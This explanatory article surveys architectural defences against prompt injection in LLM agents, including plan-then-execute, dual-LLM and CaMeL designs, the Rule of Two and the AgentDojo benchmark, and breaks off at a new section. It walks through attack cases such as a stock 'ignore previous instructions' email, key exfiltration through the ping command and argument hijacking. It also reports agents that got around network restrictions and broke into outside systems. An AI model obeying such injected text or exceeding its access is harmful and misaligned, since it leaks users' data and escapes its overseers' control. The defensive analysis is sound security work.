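# Defending LLM agents against prompt injection by architecture: guarantees, limits and utility cost

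## Prompt injection and the case for defences outside the model

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. Sometimes the attacker types this text into a chat window. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts it in an email, a web page or a shared document, and it reaches the model when the software opens that material on the user's behalf.

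Prompt injection matters most for agents, programs in which a language model chooses which tools to call to carry out a user's request, such as reading email or sending a payment. With an agent, the harm can go beyond a chatbot's bad answer to actions such as forwarding the user's mailbox. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, described that shift at a 2026 trade conference and called prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026).

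One defence against prompt injection is to train or instruct the model to resist it. Another is to assume the model will sometimes fail, and restrict what the agent can do once it has read text an attacker may have written. Developers can do this by fixing the agent's plan in advance, keeping that text away from the model that plans, or tracking where each piece of data came from.

### How an injection enters the agent loop

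An agent works in a loop, which *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes as a growing list of messages. The list starts with the developer's standing instructions, followed by the user's request. The program that surrounds the model sends it both, with a description of the available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The program, not the model, runs the tool, appends the result to the list and sends the whole list back. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. Each time the program sends the list, it first flattens it into a single string of text.

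Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about Project X and send the summary to a manager. On its first pass, the model requests a search of the mailbox. The results include an outsider's email with a line telling the reader to ignore previous instructions and send the top email in the mailbox to the attacker's address. On the second pass, the model's input contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and the attacker's line, all in the same kind of token. Markers in the input show that the line came from a tool, but the model has only a learned tendency to respect them. If it follows the attacker's line instead, it outputs a well-formed request to call the email tool with the attacker's address. An undefended program runs that call with the user's permissions, just as it would have run the call to email the manager.

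The stolen email leaves the mailbox only when the program executes the model's call. The program is ordinary code, and it can check the call before executing it.

### Probabilistic and deterministic defences

Developers can defend the model itself by training it to rank the user's instructions above those in retrieved text, or by telling it in the prompt to ignore commands inside marked passages (spotlighting). They can also add a second model that screens incoming text for attacks. These defences lower the chance that an injection works but don't eliminate it, so researchers call them probabilistic. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nasr and colleagues broke twelve published defences of this kind in 2025 using adaptive attacks, which the attacker tunes to the defence in place.

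A deterministic defence puts its check in code, so persuading the model does not change the verdict. The simplest is an allow-list of the tools the agent may call. More elaborate versions use a runtime monitor to check every call against a policy, a rule stating which calls are allowed given their arguments or the origin of their data. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the aim as a principle: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action, meaning a tool call that changes something or sends information out.

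Some defences that run outside the main model are still not deterministic. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues class detectors and filters as system-level defences because they run as separate components, but call them heuristic because an attacker who can fool one model can try to fool a second. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) makes the same distinction, listing tool allow-lists and argument checks as deterministic, and prompt guardrails, spotlighting and model-based detectors as non-deterministic. Human approval is also non-deterministic, since a tired reviewer may approve a bad tool call.

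A deterministic rule can still be a bad one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and security firms, describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Instructions hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys from a configuration file and pass them to the network command ping, whose domain-name lookup sent them to a server the attacker controlled. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but a fixed rule let ping run without approval, and that rule would have let the keys out every time.

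The position paper bases its case for code-based checks on long-standing practice in computer security. An operating system treats every program as untrusted and controls which files and connections it may use, rather than relying on the program to behave well. The paper proposes treating the model the same way. Developers can read the rules, compare them with a specification and tighten them, and as long as the enforcement code stays correct, tightening a rule never allows an attack that was previously blocked. A model's learned resistance offers no such assurance, because a small change in the attacker's wording can change the output. The paper accepts that model-level defences substantially reduce successful attacks, and that system-level controls take engineering effort, slow the agent and make it somewhat less useful. It recommends using both, with code giving the final authorisation.

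### Can a model separate instructions from data?

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no amount of training can guarantee that a model with the usual architecture will reliably tell the user's instructions from other text it reads. If they are right, the case for controls outside the model is stronger. Such a model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, using the same table for all text. The word "send" therefore gets the same numbers in the developer's instructions as in a stranger's email.

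Under a property called Semantic-Faithful Control, a model's control decisions (whether to refuse, which tool to call, what to write to memory) may depend on what an untrusted text means, but not on how the text encodes that meaning. For example, a request in plain English and the same request in base64, a scheme for writing data as letters and digits, must lead to exactly the same distribution over decisions.

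The theorem has three premises. The first is that untrusted text enters the computation that produces control decisions, which is true of any standard model because the model attends to the whole string. The second is that the model must infer a passage's source from its internal representations alone. If trusted and untrusted passages are equally common, even the best possible classifier then has an error rate of ½(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions of representations to 1 for distributions that never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, the error rate is 5%. The third premise is that any meaning has infinitely many encodings, of which training covers only finitely many. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism working solely inside the shared representations can guarantee the property for all inputs.

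The proof's central lemma shows that correct behaviour on the encodings seen in training does not guarantee correct behaviour on others. The main proof then concludes that the property fails on some unseen encoding, which does not follow. A model might treat every encoding alike even if nobody could prove it from the training record, and a model that refused every request would be useless but would trivially satisfy the property. The argument supports only the weaker conclusion that finite training cannot guarantee the property by itself.

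Semantic-Faithful Control also differs from resistance to prompt injection. A model that carried out every instruction it found in an email, whether in English or base64, would satisfy the property, because the definition lets decisions depend on meaning, but it would have no defence against injection. Conversely, a model that never followed such instructions but refused slightly more often when a text contained odd characters would violate the property without giving an attacker anything useful. The paper's corollary, that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible, therefore needs a further argument connecting the property to resistance.

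The paper's measurements do not settle the question. Trusted and untrusted text clearly overlap in their raw embeddings, since both use common words. The paper assumes that they also overlap in the later, context-dependent representations. In support, it reports the distance between instruction text and user text inside Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. This distance rose from 0.61 at the first layer to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at the last. The measure can stay well below its maximum even for distributions that do not overlap at all, so the results are consistent with the assumption but do not establish it. The paper also reports tests of five injection techniques on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Both models refused all five harmful payloads. The injected text changed the length and framing of the replies, but the paper acknowledges that such changes are not strictly violations.

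The argument gives a reason to distrust any promise of complete protection that rests on training alone. It does not show that every model has an exploitable flaw, or how often attacks on real systems succeed. Its stated scope excludes three kinds of architecture: separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, attention that structurally blocks untrusted text from control decisions, and external policy engines that authorise tool calls outside the model. The defences covered here are mostly external policy engines. They limit what a successful injection can do, but leave the model as susceptible to injection as before.

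*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* is more cautious about the theory. It only conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past model-based separation, and it lists a provably separating model as an open research problem. It also questions whether separation would be enough. An agent often has to follow instructions it finds along the way, such as those in API documentation, so banning all of them would stop it doing useful work. False data can also end up in a tool call's arguments even when the model follows no injected instruction.

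### The shared threat model

A security claim holds only against a stated attacker. Most of the designs assume roughly the same attacker as Kolluri and colleagues, who trust the user, the planner's model and the tool implementations, but not all of the data sources. The planner is the part of the agent that decides which tool to call and with what arguments. Untrusted data is any content that someone other than the user or the developer could have written.

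Costa and colleagues assume an attacker who can tamper with data that tools fetch from untrusted sources and can observe the effects of some tool calls, such as an email arriving or a counter changing on a website. The attacker cannot see the exchanges with the model or alter the developer's instructions or the tool descriptions. They treat trust and confidentiality as separate properties. For example, a search of a company database returns confidential, trusted data, while a search of the public web returns public, untrusted data.

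Under these assumptions, Kolluri and colleagues exclude jailbreaks, in which the user is the adversary, and tool poisoning, in which the malicious text is in a tool's own description. They also exclude plain mistakes. Trusting the planner means assuming only that nobody has turned it against the user, so it can still misread a request and email the wrong person.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* drops all trust in the model and asks that security hold even if the model is misaligned or contains a backdoor. It cites the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, running in internal training and evaluation with some safeguards switched off, got around network restrictions through a shared package service and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No outside attacker directed them. A defence that only keeps injected text away from a trusted planner does not address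 such a case, though a monitor that checks every action might stop it.

### AgentDojo, the common benchmark

Most measurements in this field come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment that simulates four settings, called suites, each with its own tools and stored data. A user task is an ordinary request, such as paying a bill described in a file. An attack goal is an action the injected text is meant to make the agent take. Within each suite, the benchmark pairs every user task with every attack goal.

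| Suite | Tools | User tasks | Attack goals | Pairs | Example of an attack goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 | Send a security code to the attacker |
| Slack (messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 | Send a colleague a phishing link |
| Travel (flights, hotels, restaurants) | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
| Banking (payments, statements) | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 | Send as much money as possible to the attacker |

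That makes 97 user tasks and 629 pairs. Later studies often use version 1.2.1, which has 949 pairs. According to the breakdown in *SecOPD* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injection, all the added pairs are in Workspace, which now has 560. So results from the two versions are not strictly comparable.

Each user task comes with a short program that checks the agent's answer and the state of the simulated accounts before and after the run, then returns success or failure. Each attack goal has a similar program. Debenedetti and colleagues used code rather than a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack a model judging it.

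These checks produce three figures. Benign utility, which later papers usually call the task completion rate, is the share of user tasks the agent completes with no attack present. Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. A detector that aborts the run whenever it flags an injection scores poorly on this measure even when the flag is correct. The attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the attacker's goal is met. *SecOPD* defines utility under attack more loosely, as success at the user's task under injection, so one run can count as a success for both the user and the attacker.

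AgentDojo's weak point is its attack text. The benchmark marks places in the data where an outsider could plausibly write, and researchers supply the text that goes there. Many use the same standard attack, a message that addresses the model and the user by name and insists on another task before the original one. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is easy to build a defence that stops any specific attack but fails against others, and they meant the benchmark to take new attacks as they appeared. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) placed a language model between the tools and the agent and instructed it to strip anything suspicious from each tool result. The standard attack's success rate fell to zero with GPT-4o as the agent's model, although the filter is probabilistic and offers no guarantee. Defences with and without guarantees can therefore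 both reduce the standard attack's success rate to zero, and that result cannot show which of them would withstand an attacker who adapts.

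## Fixing the agent's actions before it reads untrusted data

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues hold that untrusted input must not be able to trigger a consequential action, whether through a tool call or the agent's written output. They include written output because a reply can contain a link that sends private data to an attacker, or text that later misleads another agent. They think a general-purpose agent built on current models is unlikely to meet this standard, so they propose six design patterns for agents with narrower jobs.

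In a commentary on the paper, Simon Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, suggests applying the principle pessimistically, by assuming that anyone who gets text in front of the model controls everything it outputs from then on, including its tool calls. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, passes on a related rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. For example, a model reading a stranger's email should not be allowed to search the user's mailbox, because the stranger has no right to search it.

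Taken literally, that rule would let an email assistant do very little. Two of the patterns, action-selector and plan-then-execute, avoid this by having the model choose its actions before any untrusted data arrives. A third, context-minimisation, deletes untrusted text in the user's own message before the model writes its reply. The next section covers the remaining patterns (map-reduce, dual LLM and code-then-execute), which hand untrusted data to a separate model.

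### Action-selector

In the action-selector pattern, the model never sees the results of its actions. The developer writes a list of permitted actions, some of which may be templates, such as a database query with blanks. The model reads the user's request, picks an action from the list and fills in any blanks. Ordinary code then runs the action and shows the result to the user. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare the model to a switch statement, the programming construct that selects one of several fixed branches. A shop's chatbot might have three actions: fetch a link to the customer's last order, open the password settings, or open the payment settings.

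Instructions hidden in an order record or a product page have no effect, because that text never reaches the model. The request itself can still carry an attack, since the customer may be the attacker or may have pasted in text from a malicious website. Such a request can make the model pick the wrong action or fill a blank with the wrong value, so every action on the list has to be safe for anyone who can send a request. If the list includes returning an order, for example, code must check that the order belongs to the logged-in customer.

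Developers can get this list wrong. Infosecurity Magazine reports Fogel's warning that allow-lists have made some attacks easier, because the commands the attacker needed were already approved. The attack on Claude Code through the ping command worked this way.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a variant for a furniture retailer's chatbot that uses a list of permitted requests. The system compares the embedding of each message with the embedding of every request on the list, and runs a request if its embedding is close enough. An attacker can craft a message whose embedding is close to that of a listed request, but the system will still run only that request. A topic classifier, which only decides whether a message concerns furniture, is easier to exploit because it may let through a question about sofas that also contains an unrelated instruction.

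The pattern rules out any task that requires the model to read untrusted data. The agent can open a web page for the user but cannot summarise it, and it cannot draft a reply to an email. It also refuses legitimate requests that the developers did not foresee. Developers put most of their effort into writing the list of allowed actions, and the agent loses much of a language model's flexibility.

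### Plan-then-execute

Under plan-then-execute, the model may read tool results, but those results cannot change which tools it calls. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025), a guide to building plan-then-execute agents, describes the design as separating strategic planning from tactical execution.

The model writes a fixed list of tool calls using only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and the program stores this list before fetching any data. The program runs the calls in order and refuses any call that isn't on the list. It passes the results back to the model, which can use them to fill in whatever the list left blank. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues liken this to control-flow integrity, which stops an attacker from diverting a conventional program onto a path its developers did not intend.

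Their example is an assistant that can read and write the user's email and calendar. The user asks it to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe", and the model plans two calls:

```
calendar.read(today)
email.write(____, "john.doe@company.com")
```

The model wrote the address before it saw any calendar entries, so no entry can change it. It left the message body blank because it did not yet have the schedule. Suppose an attacker sends the user a meeting invitation with instructions to the model in its description. The program runs the first call and returns the day's entries, and the model reads the instructions and follows them. It still cannot delete the calendar, search the mailbox or email the attacker, because the plan contains no such calls.

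The attacker can, however, dictate the message that John Doe receives. The email could leave out a meeting, or ask him in the user's name to approve a payment. It could also include a link with details of the user's day encoded in the web address. If John Doe clicked the link, those details would reach the attacker. Fixing the recipient prevents the attacker from stealing the schedule directly, but John Doe has no way to tell that his employee did not write the message.

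Other requests leave more of the plan open. To "notify my regular collaborators" about a holiday, the assistant has to work out who they are from recent meetings and emails. The plan must allow an unknown number of messages to addresses the model has not yet seen, and an injection can influence who receives them. Replying to an email from the attacker is riskier still, because the attacker is the correct recipient. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a hidden instruction in such an email that makes the assistant search for additional sensitive information and encode it in the reply in invisible characters.

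Fixing the sequence of calls does not protect the values that pass between them, so an attacker may not need to give the model any instruction. *SPA* (2026), a paper on agents that keep data from one request to the next, points out that a plan can run exactly as the user intended while sending money to an account number the attacker chose. This can happen when the user asks the agent to pay an invoice that the attacker has altered. *SPA* also notes that tool poisoning can bias the planner before it has seen any tool output.

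*PlanGuard* (2026) adds a check on arguments. It leaves the ordinary agent loop running and gives a second, isolated planner only the user's request and the tool definitions. This planner produces a reference set of expected calls, each with a tool name and arguments. *PlanGuard* compares every call the agent attempts with this set. If the tool's name is not in the set, it blocks the call immediately. If the name is there but the arguments don't match, it suspends the call while a second stage checks whether the call fits the user's intent.

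The second stage is needed because models vary in how they format their output, so an exact comparison would flag harmless differences. It must also handle calls with the right tool but the wrong value, where plan-then-execute is weakest. The defense therefore firmly restricts which tools run, but its protection of the arguments depends on how well the second stage judges intent. Checking set membership alone also does not fix the order of the calls or how often each may run.

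Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email and calendar assistant to lose little utility under plan-then-execute, because its steps should rarely depend on what other people have written. This assumes that the plan format can express instructions such as "send one message to each collaborator". The loss is greater when one result determines the next step. For example, a database agent could no longer choose a different query after seeing the results of the first.

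### How permitted commands combine into a leak

A plan made up entirely of harmless-looking commands can still allow a theft. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues show this with an assistant that searches for and organises files on a computer. A user might ask it to find all tax-related PDFs and move them into a folder called Taxes. The attacker controls the name or contents of at least one file on the computer.

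If the assistant had unrestricted use of the command line, one malicious file could lead it to run any code. Under plan-then-execute, it commits to the few commands the task requires, here `find`, which locates files, and `mv`, which moves them. But an injection in one of the files can still get the model to use `find` to look for sensitive documents and `mv` to put them on a public network drive. The program runs both commands because they are permitted. Although neither is designed to send data to anyone, moving a file to a shared drive can make it public.

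The attack works because this plan fixes the commands but leaves their arguments open. The same gap exists in a simpler defence, in which the model names the tools it needs for a task and the program disables all the others. A stricter plan could name the Taxes folder as the only permitted destination, as the schedule plan named John Doe's address. An injection could then put the wrong files into Taxes but not move them anywhere else. Fixing the destination is harder when the user asks the assistant to sort a Downloads folder into categories, because each file's destination depends on its contents. A developer could still require every destination to be inside Downloads.

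The commands may also do more than the task needs. `find` can run other programs on the files it matches, so Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend replacing it with a tool that can only search. They also recommend a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains only the files and connections the agent needs. A sandbox without the network drive would stop this leak whatever the model did.

### Context-minimisation

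Action-selector and plan-then-execute both let the user's own message influence the choice of actions. That is a problem when the user is hostile, or has copied text from an attacker's website without noticing the instructions in it. Context-minimisation limits what such text can influence. The model first translates the message into a specific request, such as a database query. The program runs the query and then removes the user's message from the model's input. The model writes its reply from the remaining input.

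Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds instructions to offer a large discount. The model turns the message into a query for current offers. The system then removes the message from the model's context, so the model writes the quote using the offers without seeing the instructions. Removing the message would also protect a customer who had unknowingly pasted in an instruction to format the reply as a malicious link.

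Willison admits to being slightly confused by this pattern, but understands it to work if the returned data cannot contain any text from the original message. A database of car prices easily meets this condition. It is harder to meet when the model's own summary of the message stays in its input, because an injection can make the model copy malicious instructions into the summary.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues examine this problem in a medical chatbot. The chatbot summarises a patient's symptoms, looks for an answer in a trusted database, and consults a doctor if it finds none. It then explains the result to the patient. A patient could manipulate the explanation to make the service appear to have given false or offensive advice.

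In the basic design, the program deletes the patient's message but keeps the summary. The summary can still contain malicious instructions, and a doctor who sees it may miss them if the attacker has used invisible characters. A stronger design also deletes the summary before the model writes its explanation. The patient's text then can't directly affect the explanation, though it can still distort the summary that the doctor or the database receives. A third option restricts the summary to a structured form with no free-text fields, which leaves no room for instructions. A patient could still report false symptoms, as in any consultation.

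Each deletion makes the chatbot's answer less responsive to the patient. Once the patient's message is deleted, the explanation cannot cover details missing from the summary, and once the summary is deleted too, it cannot cover anything specific to what the patient said. The structured form preserves most of the chatbot's usefulness, but only if a rigid format can describe the symptoms.

A chatbot that answers questions about medicines from their official leaflets has a similar trade-off. Regulations may forbid it to give medical advice or mention competing products, so in one design the model selects relevant passages from the leaflet and the user sees only those, verbatim. A hostile user can still make the model skip a relevant passage, such as a warning about who should not take the drug, so the answer can be misleading even though its text is accurate.

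### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

These patterns are for developers who control how an agent works. Many people assemble agents from ready-made tools, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to models. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) offers them a coarser rule: no single agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world.

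An attacker can steal data by injection only if the agent reads untrusted content containing the attacker's instructions, has access to private data, and has an outward channel for sending that data to the attacker. A single tool can provide all three. GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, had an MCP tool that could read public bug reports, which anyone can file. The tool could also read the user's private code and create pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. Instructions in a bug report could therefore lead the agent to copy private code into a pull request that the attacker could see.

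Willison lists similar flaws in more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed most of them promptly, usually by blocking the channel through which data could leave. A user who combines tools from several sources has no vendor to do this. These channels are also hard to count, because any tool that can make a web request, load an image or show the user a link can be used to send data out.

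The trifecta concerns only data theft. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends it to other kinds of harm by widening two of the capabilities. Access to private data now also covers access to sensitive systems, and external communication now also covers the ability to change state. Under the rule, an agent may have at most two of the three capabilities within a session. If a task needs all three and the agent cannot restart with an empty context, it should run only under supervision, such as a person approving its actions.

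| Properties the agent keeps | How Email-Bot would work | Another of Meta's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input; sensitive access | Sends email only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | A travel assistant that asks for confirmation before any booking or payment |
| Untrusted input; ability to act or communicate | Has no access to sensitive data or systems, as in a test environment | A research assistant that browses the web in a sandbox without the user's session data |
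| Sensitive access; ability to act or communicate | Reads email only from trusted senders | A coding agent on a company's internal systems that filters its data by author |

An agent can also change its pair during a session. It might browse the web with no access to internal systems, then gain that access and lose its ability to communicate. The switch has to be one-way, because instructions from a web page may still be in the model's input. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) takes a related approach and proves that permanently revoking what it calls injectable tools at the first untrusted read is sufficient under stated assumptions.

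Whether an agent with only two of the properties is safe depends on how broadly one defines them. Meta's original diagram marked every pair as "safe". Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule but objected that an agent with untrusted input and the ability to change things can do damage without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the sensitive-access property covers every sensitive system, not only private ones, so an agent without it can change things only where the changes do not matter, such as in a tight sandbox. Meta then changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

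Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection but makes the rule harder to apply. Besides checking whether the agent reads private files, a developer now has to decide which of the systems the agent can alter are important. A hotel-booking agent can waste the user's money without access to any secrets, so the booking service has to count as sensitive. Fogel also said that research had already shown attacks succeeding with only two of the properties, although Infosecurity Magazine's report names no study. He called both rules helpful heuristics for limiting damage. Meta also warns that following its rule does not make an agent fully secure.

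The schedule assistant has all three properties, because it reads a private calendar, takes in outsiders' invitations and sends email. To comply with the Rule of Two without human approval, it could send email only to trusted recipients. John Doe would presumably be one of them, so he could still receive the attacker's message. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues likewise note that restricting email to recipients inside the user's organisation would prevent data theft, but that an attacker could still use the agent to tell a coworker to ignore a security alert. Plan-then-execute also lets the attacker's message through, but only to the one person the user named. The Rule of Two allows it to reach any trusted contact, but requires no plan, so it also works for agents that have to choose each step as they go.

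## Separating the model that plans from the model that reads

Under plan-then-execute, the same model writes the plan and reads the results. An injection in a calendar entry cannot add a tool call, but it still reaches the model that fills in the arguments of the planned calls. The patterns in this section use separate models. One plans and never sees untrusted data, while another reads that data and cannot call tools.

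### The dual LLM pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed this split for a personal assistant with access to its user's email. A privileged model receives the user's request and decides which tools to call. A quarantined model processes untrusted text and has no tools, and Willison advises developers to expect it to "go rogue at any moment". A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools, calls both models and displays results to the user.

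The controller saves each tool result, and each answer from the quarantined model, in a variable. The privileged model knows the variable's name and can pass it on, but never sees what it contains. Willison traces a request to summarise the user's latest email:

| Step | Privileged model | Controller | Quarantined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sees the user's request; asks for the latest email as `$VAR1` | Fetches the email and saves its text in `$VAR1` | Sees nothing yet |
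| 2 | Sees only the name `$VAR1`; asks for a summary of it | Puts the email's text into the prompt in place of `$VAR1` | Sees the prompt and the email; writes a summary |
| 3 | Sees only the name `$VAR2`; asks to display it to the user | Saves the summary in `$VAR2`, inserts it into the reply and displays it | Sees nothing further |

Suppose the email tells the assistant to delete all the user's messages. The quarantined model reads this and may try to obey, but it has no tool for deleting anything. If it wrote a valid delete command into its summary, the controller would display the command as text, because the controller takes commands only from the privileged model.

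The privileged model can also pass a variable to a tool as an argument. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a quarantined model finds an email address in a document, and the controller saves it in a variable. The privileged model then writes a call to the email tool with the variable's name as the recipient. The controller substitutes the real address only when it executes the call.

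The design depends on keeping the quarantined model's text away from the privileged model. Willison allows one exception for answers that code can verify, such as a choice from a fixed set of categories. Free text must stay in a variable even after several models have processed it, because a model that reads an injection can reproduce it in its output.

Not every system called a dual LLM follows this rule. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of multi-agent systems, includes a "dual-LLM" defence in which the quarantined model summarises each tool result and the privileged model reads the summary. The quarantined model's prompt warns that the content may be hostile and tells it to copy only plain facts, such as file names and numbers. An attacker who gets an instruction into the summary can still reach the model that can use the tools. This version is therefore a probabilistic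 filter, and its test results don't apply to Willison's design.

The user still reads what the quarantined model writes, even if the controller keeps the two models apart. In Willison's hypothetical example, a summary contains instructions to copy a block of encoded text, which holds the user's private data, into a website in exchange for a funny picture of a monkey. He would also restrict links and images in the summary to approved sites.

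How much an attacker can steal this way depends on what the quarantined model reads. A model that sees only the attacker's own email has nothing else to leak, but if a model drafts a reply from several of the user's emails, an injection in one can make it hide the contents of the others in the draft. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn of this risk for their email assistant, and add that the draft could carry a new injection to the user's coworkers. Developers can reduce the risk by giving each quarantined call only the data it needs.

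Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant more complicated to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake in a later feature could let untrusted text reach the privileged model. It also offers no protection if the user pastes an attacker's text into the request, because the privileged model treats the whole request as trusted input.

### Map-reduce

Map-reduce is a simple version of the same idea, suited to processing many items in the same way. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that must find the files containing this month's invoices and email the information to the accounting department. If one model read all the files, a single malicious file could contain instructions to open other documents and send them to the attacker.

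In the map step of map-reduce, the program starts a separate model for each file. The model has no harmful tools and answers only whether its file contains an invoice. In the reduce step, the agent gathers the files marked "yes" and sends the email.

A malicious file can make the model that reads it answer "yes" when the true answer is "no". The attacker could have done the same by putting a fake invoice in the folder. The malicious file cannot affect the answer for any other file, because no other model reads it.

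The reduce step also needs protection, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest two designs for it. One uses no language model and combines the answers with an operation that a few false inputs cannot distort much. The other uses a model with tools, but code first checks that each answer has a safe form, such as a number.

The invoice agent uses a model to write and send the email. The protection holds only if that model doesn't read the text of the matching files, or their names if an attacker could have chosen them. Otherwise a malicious file could pass as an invoice in the map step and inject instructions into the model in the reduce step. Ordinary code can attach the files to the email so that the model doesn't have to read them.

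The same approach prevents the leak in the file-organising assistant, where an injection used permitted commands to move private documents to a shared drive. A separate model reads each file and picks a category from a fixed list, and the controller moves the file to the matching folder. An injection can put the malicious file in the wrong folder but cannot affect the user's other files.

Some tasks need more than a yes-or-no answer. To rank job applicants, for example, a separate model can convert each résumé into fixed fields, such as years of experience and highest degree, which ordinary code then compares. An applicant can still raise their own score with a dishonest résumé, but cannot use it to make the system ignore everyone who worked for a particular company.

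For a coding agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a quarantined model convert outside documentation into a formal description of the available functions, with names of at most 30 characters. They consider an injection unlikely to survive this conversion, but that is a weaker assurance than limiting the quarantined model to yes-or-no answers would give. The coding agent also loses the explanations and examples that programmers usually rely on.

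### Plans written as programs

In the code-then-execute pattern, the privileged model writes a complete program before the agent reads any untrusted data. The program can call tools, and it can call a quarantined model to process text. If the user asks the agent to send today's schedule to John Doe, the program reads the calendar, has a quarantined model format the entries, and emails the result to the address the user gave.

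A program can express plans that a fixed list of calls cannot. It can loop over a list of addresses, for example to message each of the user's regular collaborators about a holiday. It can also compute with values the privileged model never sees. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a hiring assistant whose privileged model writes a template for stating how many more years of experience one candidate has than the others. Quarantined models extract the years of experience from each résumé, and the program calculates the difference and fills in the template.

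*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that control-flow integrity for such a program means untrusted data may decide which of its existing branches runs, but cannot add a new one.

An attacker can still exploit the branches already in the agent's plan. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) study agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Such an agent's plan usually includes a step for dismissing cookie notices. An attacker can place an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice, so that the agent, still following its plan, clicks on it and lands on a malicious website. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering.

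The privileged model also needs a description of each tool's output structure in advance, because it writes a program for data it has not seen. An ordinary agent can call a tool and infer the structure from the result. AgentDojo's tool descriptions omit the output structure, so Peters-Gill and colleagues added it for their tests. FIDES, covered in the next section, has its planner choose one call at a time instead of writing a whole program, while still hiding the contents of variables.

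The best-known code-then-execute system is CaMeL, from Google DeepMind. The name is short for "capabilities for machine learning" (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*). CaMeL's privileged model writes its plan in a restricted version of Python, a language that current models already write well. A custom interpreter executes the plan step by step and makes all the tool calls.

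These plans cannot define their own functions (*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, 2026) or contain arbitrary while-loops, which repeat until some condition changes (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). Such restrictions make a plan easier to analyse. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) goes further and argues for replacing Python with a purpose-built language. Python lets a variable's type change during a run and lets errors redirect the program, which makes it hard to tell in advance where information can go.

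Willison points out that splitting the work between two models also has a privacy benefit. Planning requires a capable model, but extracting an address from an email does not, so the quarantined model could be small enough to run on the user's own device. The company hosting the privileged model would then receive the user's request but not the contents of the emails.

### How an attacker's value gets into a correct program

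Suppose the user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The privileged model might write this program, simplified from one of Willison's examples:

```
email = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Find Bob's address", email, returns=EmailAddress)
send_email(recipient=address,
           subject="Tomorrow",
           body="See you at the meeting.")
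```

An attacker who wrote the email, or text quoted in it, can include a line telling the quarantined model to use `bob@attacker.example`. The model returns that address, the controller accepts it because it has the right format, and the program sends the message to the attacker. The program still makes the three calls the user's request required, in the right order.

The attacker gains little from a reminder, but a request to send Bob a confidential document would follow the same steps. A false address in the email would be enough for the attack, even without a hidden command, as with the altered invoice under plan-then-execute.

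Separation prevents untrusted text from determining which tool calls are made, but the text can still determine the values those calls use. Willison's original pattern has this flaw, and he writes that he learned of it from the work on CaMeL, two years after proposing the pattern. Foerster and colleagues call the missing protection data-flow security. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* models attacks on dual LLM agents with an attacker who chooses the quarantined model's answer and can base it on any secrets in the query.

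Restricting the format of the answer does not help here. It works for the invoice agent because a false "yes" affects only the file that produced it. The attacker's email address has the same format as Bob's, and the message goes to whichever address the quarantined model returns. To stop the attack, the interpreter needs a record of where the address came from.

### Labels and policies in CaMeL

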